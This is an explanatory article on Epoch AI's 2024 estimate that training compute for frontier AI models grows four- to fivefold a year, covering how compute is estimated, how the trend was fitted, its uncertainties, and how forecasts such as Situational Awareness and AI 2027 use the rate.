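# Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training compute grows 4–5x per year

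## What did Sevilla and Roldán measure, and how?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated that the training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. They published the estimate on 28 May 2024 in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. They recommended the figure as a summary of recent growth and as a baseline for forecasts, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

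Compute that grows 4x a year doubles every 6 months, and at 5x a year it doubles roughly every 5 months. Forecasters often count growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so 4x a year is 0.60 OOM a year and 5x is 0.70. The difference compounds, and after five years compute has increased about 1,000-fold at 4x a year and about 3,100-fold at 5x.

### What counts as training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Large totals are usually written in the form 2e25, which means 2 × 10^25 and is about Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.

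The count covers only the final training run, the one that produces the finished model. Developers often train a system several times to choose its settings, but Sevilla, Heim and colleagues left those runs out of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) because papers often don't report them. The figure is therefore smaller than the total compute used to develop a model, and that total could grow at a different rate. For the final version, Epoch AI counted both the first large-scale training on broad data (pre-training) and the later fine-tuning, according to its *Epoch Database Guide* as it stood in early 2024.

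OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post better known as "AI and Compute", named better algorithms, more data and more compute as three drivers of AI progress. Forecasters track compute partly because it is the only one of the three that is easy to quantify. It also correlates with performance. Sevilla and Roldán cite an Epoch estimate that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from greater scale.

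The estimate measures training compute, which is an input to a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Sevilla, call training compute the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before release. They add that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Newer systems also improve by using more compute when answering and by training on data generated by other models.

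### Estimating one model's compute

Some developers publish the total. When they don't, Epoch prefers to count the operations. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them with its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a pass forward through the model costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. This costs about twice as much as the forward pass because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each layer requires two calculations of roughly the forward pass's size: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Two plus four makes six:

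training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For example, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the model has about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or about 3e23 FLOP. The formula ignores attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, which typically takes less than 10% of the compute in models of this kind. Tokens count each time a model trains on them, and in "mixture of experts" designs, where only part of the network handles each token, only the active parameters count.

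The other route goes through the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised peak speed that a real training run achieves. *Estimation*, a page in Epoch AI's database documentation, puts it at around 30–50% for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The page gives ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model, as an example. OpenAI disclosed that training it took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, a peak speed of 1.25e14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 0.3 gives 8.1e21 FLOP. The utilisation is a guess, and so is the number format, which determines the peak speed.

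The two methods tend to give similar results when both can be used. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI gets 7.7e23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4e23 from the operation count. OpenAI made the same comparison for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the results differed by about 7%.

When a developer discloses neither set of inputs, Epoch AI has to infer training compute from other evidence. For GPT-4, it used secondhand reports of the chips and training time. For some other models, it uses benchmark scores. It collects results on many benchmarks for models whose compute it knows, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and finds the compute that would match the undisclosed model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, withholding each model's compute in turn, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For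 DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP against a true 1.0e24. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also reflect the extra computation they do while answering. Its estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, 5e25 FLOP, is the largest in the 2024 analysis and rests partly on this kind of inference from benchmark scores.

Each database entry has a confidence label. At the time of the 2024 analysis, these labels were defined in words. Epoch AI introduced numerical definitions three weeks later, on 19 June, according to its *Changelog*.

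| Label | Meaning in early 2024 | Later 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Sources report all the inputs; no significant assumptions | within a factor of 3 |
| Likely | Some inputs assumed, but most key information available | within a factor of 10 |
| Speculative | Several assumptions that could be wrong | within a factor of 31 |

GPT-4 is the documentation's own example of "Speculative". Taken literally, the label allows anything from about 6e23 to 6e26 FLOP.

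Errors of that size would make a ranking of individual models unreliable, but they affect a growth rate less. If Epoch overestimates as often in 2012 as in 2023, the points scatter more widely around the trend, but its slope hardly changes. A bias that grows over time is more serious. If the estimates were right in 2010 but had drifted to three times too high by 2024, a true growth rate of 4.0x a year would appear as about 4.3x. If the same drift happened over six years, it would appear as 4.8x, so guesswork about undisclosed models can distort a trend more when it is fitted to recent years alone.

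### The database

Sevilla and Roldán drew on Epoch's list of "notable" models. A model qualified if it met any one of four criteria:

- a paper with more than 1,000 citations presented it
- it set a new best result on a recognised benchmark
- it had historical importance
- it went into a product with significant use

The database held 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. The 2022 paper had 98, covering 2010 to early 2022.

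Sevilla and Roldán say that the list omits some notable models and lacks compute figures for others. These gaps are unlikely to be random. Companies disclose less about their closed commercial systems, and Sevilla and colleagues had already warned that their sample leaned towards academic publications, English-language work, and large, recent models. They expected that including more small, little-cited models would have shortened the doubling time for recent years. By that reasoning, the bias towards large models makes growth across the whole field look slower than it was.

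Epoch AI has also changed its inclusion criteria since then. The citation threshold on its *Inclusion* page is now more than 5,000, and a new criterion sets a minimum training cost of $1 million. Anyone who refits the trend on today's database is therefore using models selected by different criteria, as well as data from a longer period.

### Which models are at the frontier

Sevilla and Roldán defined a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute on the day of its release. This separates the largest models from the full set of notable models, which mixes giant commercial systems with modest academic ones. A model that made the top ten in 2015 stays in the sample even after much larger models are released.

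In their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues had instead used a statistical cut-off. They called a model "large-scale" if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time. (A standard deviation measures how widely values typically spread around their mean.) They chose 0.76 because it reproduced the set of large models they had first picked out by eye.

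Sevilla and Roldán replaced this rule with a running top ten because the old rule was more sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute. The average and the spread both depend on every small model in the window, so adding a batch of minor academic systems to the database can shift the threshold for "large" even if the largest models stay the same. A running top ten ignores those small systems. On the same 2010–2024 data, the old rule gives growth of 3.7x a year and the new one gives 5.3x. Epoch AI has since tightened the definition again, and by November 2026 its data page counted only the top five.

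Sevilla and Roldán also analyzed language models released since June 2017, when the Transformer, now the field's dominant design, appeared. They looked separately at the largest models from each of three companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI. Anthropic had released too few models to show a trend.

### Fitting the trend

Something that multiplies by the same factor every year traces a curve that soon shoots off the page, but its logarithm climbs in a straight line. Sevilla and Roldán therefore fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, a log-linear fit:

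log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (date in years)

The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, so training compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year. A slope of 0.60 means compute grows 4x per year.

Sevilla and Roldán used the bootstrap to estimate how much the slope depends on which models happen to be in the sample. They drew models at random from the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, until they had a new sample of the same size in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all. They then fitted the line again and recorded its slope. They did this 1,000 times and took the range containing the middle 90% of the slopes as the 90% confidence interval. For all notable models, it was 3.7x to 4.6x a year. The interval accounts for chance differences in which models were sampled, but not for a bias that every resample shares, such as a whole class of models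 missing from the database.

A straight line may also be the wrong shape, so they compared four:

- a simple exponential, with one constant growth rate
- a kinked exponential, whose growth rate changes at one date
- a discontinuous exponential, which can also jump up or down at that date
- a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate itself keeps rising

For each of the two shapes with a break, Sevilla and Roldán searched for the break date that gave the best score, considering only dates with at least ten models on each side.

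More flexible curves always fit past data at least as well as simpler ones, so the comparison has to charge them for their flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this by formula:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here n is the number of models, k the number of adjustable quantities in the curve, and L the likelihood of the data if the curve is right. A lower score is better. With 333 models, each extra quantity adds about 5.8 points, so it lowers the score only if the better fit subtracts more than that. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that a gap between two scores is insignificant below 2 points, weak evidence from 2 to 5 and strong evidence from 5 to 10.

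For all notable models, the simple exponential scored about 6 points better than the kinked one, which counts as "strong" evidence on that scale. But when Sevilla and Roldán repeated the comparison on the bootstrap samples, the kinked curve scored better in 42% of them. They declined to call either result robust.

Their other check was 10-fold cross-validation. It splits the models into ten groups, fits the curve to nine of them, measures the curve's error on the tenth, and repeats until each group has been left out once. A curve that fits random variation in the data too closely does poorly on the models left out. For Google DeepMind's models, a curve with a break did better on the BIC but not in cross-validation, and Sevilla and Roldán kept the simple exponential. If the groups are random, as is usual, the models left out come from the same years as the rest, so the test gives little evidence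 of how well a curve would predict the future.

### Earlier estimates

The 2018 OpenAI post started this line of work, and both estimation methods come from it. Using data from 15 systems, OpenAI found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly 10-fold each year. Compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program.

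Four years later, with a larger sample, Sevilla and colleagues found much slower growth than OpenAI had. Compute doubled about every 6 months from 2010 to 2022, after decades of doubling about every 20 months. When they limited their data to the years between AlexNet and AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. OpenAI could have measured an unusually fast period, but Sevilla and colleagues preferred the explanation that a separate class of very large, expensive models had emerged in late 2015 and that OpenAI had fitted a single trend to both groups. Within the large-scale class, compute doubled only about every 10 months, or grew 2.3x a year, though they had few models in that class and allowed that the slower pace might be noise.

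In December 2023, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined whether growth had slowed. He used Epoch's data but kept only models with at least 10% of the compute of the previous record holder. A kinked line with slower growth after the bend scored 32 BIC points better than a straight one, far beyond the threshold for strong evidence. Lohn took this as an early sign that rising costs and diminishing returns were holding developers back. Sevilla and Roldán considered the 10% rule more sensitive to outliers than their own top-ten rule, but their sample also showed growth slowing, around 2018.

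## How well do the data support 4–5x a year?

Sevilla and Roldán fitted growth rates to eight overlapping groups of models. They summarized the results as "4–5x a year", a range that no single fit produced.

| Models | Period, ending May 2024 | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| Frontier models, recent | from about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
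| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x |
| Top ten language models, recent | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |
| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5–10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8–6.1x |
| Meta AI's largest models | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8–10.1x |

Four of the eight rates lie between 4x and 5x, and the other four are higher. The groups share many of their models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate datasets would provide. GPT-4 is in six of the groups, so a large error in Epoch's estimate of its training compute would push all six rates in the same direction.

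The fits for individual companies use few models, and their intervals are wide. When Sevilla and Roldán included only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, they got 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. The company data are compatible with growth of 5x a year, but also with much slower and much faster rates.

Sevilla and Roldán also fitted the notable models released since their previous update in February 2022. They got 4.4x a year and took this as a sign that the trend had held. But the interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x, so these two years of data could hardly have contradicted the trend. The low end is roughly the pace of the decades before 2010, and the high end is faster than the tenfold yearly growth that OpenAI reported in 2018.

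Sevilla and Roldán label their intervals inconsistently. For the top language models and for Meta AI, they write 90% in the main text and 80% in the summary table. For the date of the 2018 slowdown, they write 80% in the main text and 90% in an appendix table, although their note introducing the appendix tables says all the intervals there are 80%. If 80% is correct and the errors are roughly normal, the 90% intervals would be about 28% wider than the published ones on a logarithmic scale. The 90% interval for the recent frontier growth rate would then be about 3.4x to 5.1x per year.

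### The slowdown around 2018

A simple exponential describes the training compute of frontier models poorly. Over 2010–2024, a kinked curve scored 38 BIC points better, and a curve that can also jump at the break scored 44 points better. On the scale Lohn used, a 5-point difference is strong evidence. Both curves also beat the simple exponential in every bootstrap sample, so the result doesn't depend on a handful of models. A hyperbolic curve, which represents a growth rate that keeps rising, scored 37 points worse than the simple exponential.

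If growth did slow, the 5.3x rate for 2010–2024 averages a faster period and a slower one, and describes neither. Sevilla and Roldán got 6.9x a year for frontier models using only data up to June 2020, and preferred 4.2x for the years after about 2018. They concluded that "4x a year" best describes recent frontier growth, but said they were not confident in this.

The date of the break is uncertain. The estimate is January 2018 for the curve with a kink (interval October 2016 to August 2019) and August 2018 for the curve with a jump (September 2014 to June 2020). Both fits leave out two Go-playing programs, discussed below. Cross-validation also supports the slowdown much less than the BIC does. Without the Go programs, adding a kink lowers the mean squared error on held-out models only from 0.53 to 0.51, and adding a jump raises it to 0.54.

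Sevilla and Roldán's tentative explanation is a "compute overhang". Until about 2018, experiments were small relative to the computing power developers could have used. Once developers saw that deep learning improved with scale, they could increase training compute quickly by adding chips to small clusters. Beyond roughly 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build.

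OpenAI's figures fit this account. Most of the results it tracked from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips (GPUs), and the large-scale results of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. The faster chips of the second period peaked at about 1e13 FLOP/s. At OpenAI's usual assumption of 33% utilisation, 100 of them would have needed almost a year to perform 1e22 operations.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues listed four other possible causes of slow growth among the largest models: the chip shortage of 2020–2022, the difficulty of engineering large clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies had kept secret. The shortage came too late to start a slowdown in 2018, but it could have prolonged one. Secret models would mean that the slowdown partly reflects missing data. Compute totals alone can't show which explanation is right, but the answer matters for forecasting because an overhang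 ends only once, while a budget limit could keep tightening.

### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

The size of the slowdown depends on two Go-playing programs from DeepMind, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than other models of their time. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero did in 2017.

Growth measured from AlphaGo Zero onwards is therefore very small for several years. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling of the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. A run would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 to stay on OpenAI's 2018 trend. Sevilla and colleagues had the same problem in 2022 when they looked only at models that set a new compute record. From 2015 to 2022, the record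 doubled about once a year with the two programs included, and noticeably faster without them.

Sevilla and Roldán left both programs out of their preferred estimate. Their appendix has the fits with and without them:

| AlphaGo programs | Curve | Growth per year after the break | Interval | BIC points better than simple exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Kinked | 3.3x | 2.8–4.1x | 38 |
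| Included | With a jump | 4.4x | 3.7–5.3x | 44 |
| Excluded | Kinked | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x | 21 |
| Excluded | With a jump | 4.8x | 3.8–6.0x | 19 |

The kinked curve is sensitive to the two programs because its two segments have to meet. AlphaGo raises the meeting point, so the second segment climbs less steeply to reach the models of 2024. A curve with a jump can drop after AlphaGo and climb more steeply from a lower start.

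In their main text, Sevilla and Roldán present 3.3x a year as the best fit when the AlphaGo programs are included. But the curve with a jump scores 6 points better on the same data, and a footnote names it as their preferred one. If the best-scoring curve is used in each case, including the programs makes almost no difference, with growth of 4.4x with them and 4.2x without them. When the programs are excluded, the two curves score less than 2 points apart, so the data give no good reason to choose 4.2x over 4.8x. Over five years, compute grows about 390-fold at 3.3x a year, 1,300-fold at 4.2x and 2,500-fold at 4.8x.

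The case for excluding the programs is that they are, in Sevilla and Roldán's words, "non-central examples" of modern machine learning. Both were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward, and most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Erben and colleagues later calculated that AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4e13 FLOP to generate a move and about 1e11 FLOP to train on it, so more than 99% of its compute went into playing games.

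Erben and three colleagues, including Sevilla, nevertheless concluded that self-play clearly counts as training compute, since the games depended on the network's current state and were used directly to update it. If they are right, AlphaGo Zero's large total is correct, and any argument for excluding it has to be that the project was unusual.

Heavy spending on reinforcement learning was unusual in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Such spending has since become normal at the frontier. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI prioritized scaling post-training when it developed GPT-5. Leaving out two extreme projects is reasonable for a trend that ends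 in May 2024, as long as the other fits are also reported. A forecaster who refits the trend today and excludes models for the same reason would drop part of the current frontier.

### Why language models grew faster

Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x per year, about twice the frontier rate. Sevilla and Roldán attribute the difference to language models catching up, since they started small, grew quickly as they became popular, and slowed once they were the largest models in the field.

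Language models started from very little training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training the original Transformer of June 2017 took about 7e18 FLOP. GPT-3 took more than 40,000 times as much three years later. Growth that fast has to end when language models reach the frontier, because their training compute can then grow no faster than the frontier does.

The ten largest language models at each date show such a slowdown. A simple exponential fitted to the whole period since June 2017 gives growth of about 10x a year. A kinked curve fits better, by 15 BIC points, with growth slowing to 5.0x a year after a break around June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3. The interval for the break runs from April 2019 to December 2021.

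A curve with a jump fits about equally well and gives 6.7x a year after the break, so Sevilla and Roldán allow that top language models may have been growing by up to 7x a year. The wider group of notable language models shows no clear slowdown either, since a simple exponential scored 10 points better than a kinked one. The catch-up explanation could still be right, because smaller language models can keep closing the gap after the largest have reached the frontier, but the evidence for it comes from a fairly small number of top models.

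### Other definitions of the frontier

Changing the number of models in the running top list made little difference. For every size from the top 5 to the top 20, the simple exponential gave growth of between 5.15x and 5.44x a year since 2010, and a curve with a break fit better in all bootstrap samples. This check is weaker than it looks, because every model in the top 5 is also in the top 20. A later Epoch AI analysis, which broke down training compute growth by cause, also found stable slopes for the top 5, 10 and 15, and similar results whether the data began in 2017, 2018 or 2019.

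Changing the kind of rule used to select frontier models affects the estimate more. The statistical cut-off of 2022 gives growth of 3.7x a year, with an interval of 3.4x to 4.0x, entirely below the 4.9–5.7x for the running top ten.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in their study of training costs, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Selecting models by their distance from the overall trend left out many early models and produced a flatter slope than the other methods. They too preferred a running top ten.

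Using the top ten models may instead overstate growth. The 2022 database of Sevilla and colleagues had 20 models from 2010–2016 and 79 from 2016–2022. The top ten therefore covered a large share of the field in the early years but only the very largest models later. That shift could raise the measured growth rate even if the relative spread of model sizes stayed the same. It would mostly affect the 5.3x rate, which uses the early years, and matter less for the rates after 2018.

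### Retrodicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

As a final check, Sevilla and Roldán tried to retrodict the largest models of 2023, that is, to work out from an earlier starting point what their compute should have been. They started from GPT-3, released in late May 2020 with 3e23 FLOP. GPT-4 followed 2.8 years later and Gemini Ultra 3.5 years later, so at 4x a year the calculation for GPT-4 is:

3e23 × 4^2.8 ≈ 1.5e25 FLOP

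The same method at other growth rates gives:

| | March 2023 (GPT-4) | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate | 2e25 | 5e25 |
| At 4x a year | 1.5e25 | 3.8e25 |
| At 5x a year | 2.7e25 | 8.4e25 |
| At 3.2x a year | 7.8e24 | 1.8e25 |
| At 6.9x a year | 6.7e25 | 2.6e26 |

The training compute estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the 4x and 5x projections. They imply growth since GPT-3 of about 4.5x a year for GPT-4 and about 4.3x for Gemini Ultra.

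This is weak confirmation, because both models were in the data that produced the 4–5x figure. The match also depends on the starting point. If Sevilla and Roldán had started from AlphaGo Zero in late 2017, at about 2e23 FLOP, growth of 4x a year would have predicted nearly twenty times Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra by December 2023.

The compute estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are uncertain. Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative", which, taken literally, is consistent with growth of 1.3x to 15x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The Gemini Ultra estimate is partly inferred from benchmark scores.

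A fairer test uses only what a forecaster could have known in 2020. Sevilla and Roldán ran this test too, fitting the data from 2010 to June 2020. They found that compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Projected from GPT-3 to December 2023, the lower rate gives a little over a third of the compute estimated for Gemini Ultra, and the higher rate gives five times that estimate, a difference of about 15-fold. Sevilla and Roldán considered the projection reasonably consistent with the models that followed, but acknowledged that it was much more uncertain.

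A forecaster interested in the largest models would naturally have used the frontier rate, which gave the worse of the two projections. The bootstrap intervals were 2.7–3.8x per year for notable models and 5.9–8.0x for frontier models, and the 4.3–4.5x implied by GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra lies outside both. These intervals measure uncertainty about the past growth rate, and a forecast needs a wider margin because that rate can change.

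## How have forecasts of future AI used the growth rate?

Sevilla and Roldán expected their baseline of 4–5x a year to hold in the near future unless new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs changed it. Growth could slow if data, power, chip production or investors' willingness to pay ran short. It could also speed up, for example if investors spent heavily because they expected explosive economic growth.

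Some forecasters have projected the rate forward unchanged. Two well-known forecasts of rapid AI progress, Situational Awareness and AI 2027, use their own compute growth rates.

### Can 4x a year last until 2030?

In August 2024, three months after the growth estimate, Sevilla, Roldán and five colleagues examined the bottlenecks in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* The largest training runs had by then used about 5e25 FLOP, so six more years at 4x a year would give:

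5e25 × 4^6 ≈ 2e29 FLOP

Epoch AI's "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run using about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 would probably be feasible by 2030. For each bottleneck it considered, the report estimated what one developer could obtain by then and how large a run that would support. It counted chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total processing speed.

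| Bottleneck | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | n/a | 3e30–1e32 |

Latency limits training because a model has to process batches of data one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time. Larger batches help only up to a point. The latency limit is still far off. The estimate for data has the widest range, mainly because nobody knows how much images, audio and video can add to the roughly 500 trillion words of text on the indexed web.

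Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 4e25 FLOP model, on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 megawatts. A 2e29 FLOP run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, so the run would need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 GW. Epoch projected that AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 GW and assumed that one company could put 26% of it into a single run. That gives 8 GW, not much more than the run would need.

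The low ends of the power and data ranges are also below 2e29 FLOP. If power limited the largest run to 2e28 FLOP, growth over the six years would average 2.7x a year. At 5x a year, the largest run would reach 7.8e29 FLOP in the same period, nearly four times the size that Epoch judged likely to be feasible. The study therefore supports the lower end of the 4–5x range better than the upper end.

It is also a study of what developers could do. The chips and buildings for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch left open whether anyone would pay. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted a slowdown soon, because investors unsure of their returns would increase spending in steps and larger projects take longer to build. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published the same year, argued that growth would probably continue to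 2030. It named investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most credible reasons for a change of pace.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the 2e29 figure as a premise in its argument that more compute, more data and better algorithms will keep making AI systems more capable.

### Extending the rate directly

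The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for policymakers, puts recent growth at about 5x a year, the upper end of Epoch's range. It calculates that if this continues, developers could train models in 2030 with roughly 3,000 times today's compute, which equals five more years at that rate. But a summary box in the same chapter lists possible growth of 125-fold by 2030, which equals only three years at 5x. The largest runs had probably passed 1e26 FLOP by 2025. Growing 3,000-fold from that level would give 3e29 FLOP, a little above the size Epoch considered feasible, while growing 125-fold would give about 1e28.

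The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says the projection depends on funding. It estimates computing costs of about $500 million for a frontier training run and $1–10 billion for the next generation. If AI products failed to earn enough, companies might cut investment sharply, and further gains would depend more on better algorithms.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Sevilla and Roldán for growth in training compute of about 4x a year. It attributes this to computing power per dollar, which improves 1.5x a year, and spending, which grows 2.5x, for a combined 3.75x. Algorithms that need less compute for the same result contribute another 3x. The product is 11.25x, which the paper rounds down to 10x a year of growth in *effective compute*, or training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

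Forecasts that use effective compute depend on a second uncertain number, the rate of algorithmic progress, which the Safety Report puts at 2–6x a year. Multiplying that by the 4–5x growth in training compute gives 8–30x a year, and most of that range comes from the uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series Situational Awareness in June 2024. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he argued that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. He called his method "counting the OOMs". It adds up orders of magnitude from two sources:

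- training compute, at about 0.5 OOM a year
- algorithmic efficiency, also at about 0.5 OOM a year

The sum is 1 OOM, or tenfold growth, in effective compute each year. Aschenbrenner separately treated a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means changes that help a model use the abilities it already has. Examples include having it work through a problem step by step, giving it tools, and training it on human feedback.

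Situational Awareness, a forecast known for its short timelines, credits Epoch AI with its compute estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 and with a chart of notable models over time. The passage doesn't mention Epoch's May 2024 report. It assumes that compute grows 3.2x a year (0.5 orders of magnitude), which is slower than the 4–5x (0.60–0.70 orders of magnitude) that Epoch's data supported.

Aschenbrenner argued less cautiously from past progress. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expected a second jump of the same size by the end of 2027. He estimated that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2 and that algorithms added 1–2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so the first jump took about 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute. Four years at his trend rate of 1 OOM a year would add only 4. His headline figure for the second jump, about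 5 OOMs (100,000-fold), therefore needs more compute than the trend gives. He considered 2 extra OOMs of compute by the end of 2027 very likely and 3 plausible, and the higher figure plus 2 OOMs from algorithms gives 5.

Epoch's faster rate would help close this gap, since 4–5x a year yields 2.4 to 2.8 OOMs of compute in four years. But it doesn't support the comparison with schoolchildren that Aschenbrenner uses to translate OOMs into abilities. He called that comparison imperfect himself, and he warned that developers were running out of internet text and that training could stall without new methods.

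### AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) derives the compute for OpenBrain's training runs from the supply of chips instead of extending a trend in training compute. He takes the historical improvement in chip efficiency from Epoch AI and checks his estimates of companies' chip holdings against Epoch's.

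The calculation starts with the world's stock of AI chips. Dean expected chips to become 1.35x more efficient each year and production to grow 1.65x, held back by shortages of fast memory and of the equipment that packages it with processors. Together these make world capacity grow about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. He also expected the leading company's share of that capacity to grow about 1.5x a year:

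2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4x a year

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew 3x a year in 2023–2025 and will grow perhaps 2.5x a year to 2027.

The size of a training run then depends on how much of its capacity the company uses for training, and for how long. For Agent-1, the second model in the scenario, world capacity is 18 million H100-equivalents, the leader has 9% of it, and 40% of that share goes to training:

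18 million × 0.09 × 0.40 ≈ 650,000 H100-equivalents

An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation over eight months, or 2.1e7 seconds:

650,000 × 1e15 × 0.30 × 2.1e7 ≈ 4e27 FLOP

The same steps give the chips behind the other two runs.

| Model | Training period | H100-equivalents in training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 240,000 | 1e27 |
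| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 650,000 | 4e27 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 1.9 million | 2e28 |

Training compute rises 20-fold in 22 months, or about 5x a year, which is faster than the company's 3.4x growth in chips. This is partly because Agent-2 trains for twelve months and the earlier models for eight, and partly because Dean rounded his figures. His inputs for Agent-0 multiply out to about 1.5e27. Without rounding, training compute grows about 3.9x a year, close to Epoch's lower figure of 4x, though Dean used a different method. His weakest input is probably the 40% that goes to training, which he calls a best guess.

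Training compute matters less in the last part of the scenario. During 2027, the share of OpenBrain's compute that goes to training falls to 20%, and the share for research experiments rises to 35%. Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add only about 1e28 FLOP of further training. In early 2027, automated researchers make algorithmic progress 4 times as fast as human researchers would alone, and by the end of the year they make it 2,000 times as fast. The ending of AI 2027 depends on those multipliers, so a reader could accept every compute figure in the scenario and still reject the ending.

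### Four figures for March 2027

A common starting point makes the forecasts easier to compare. Four years after GPT-4 (2.1e25 FLOP, March 2023), the largest run would be:

| Basis | Growth since GPT-4 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2x a year (Situational Awareness) | 100-fold | 2e27 |
| 4x a year | 256-fold | 5e27 |
| 5x a year | 625-fold | 1.3e28 |
| AI 2027 (Agent-2) | about 950-fold | 2e28 |

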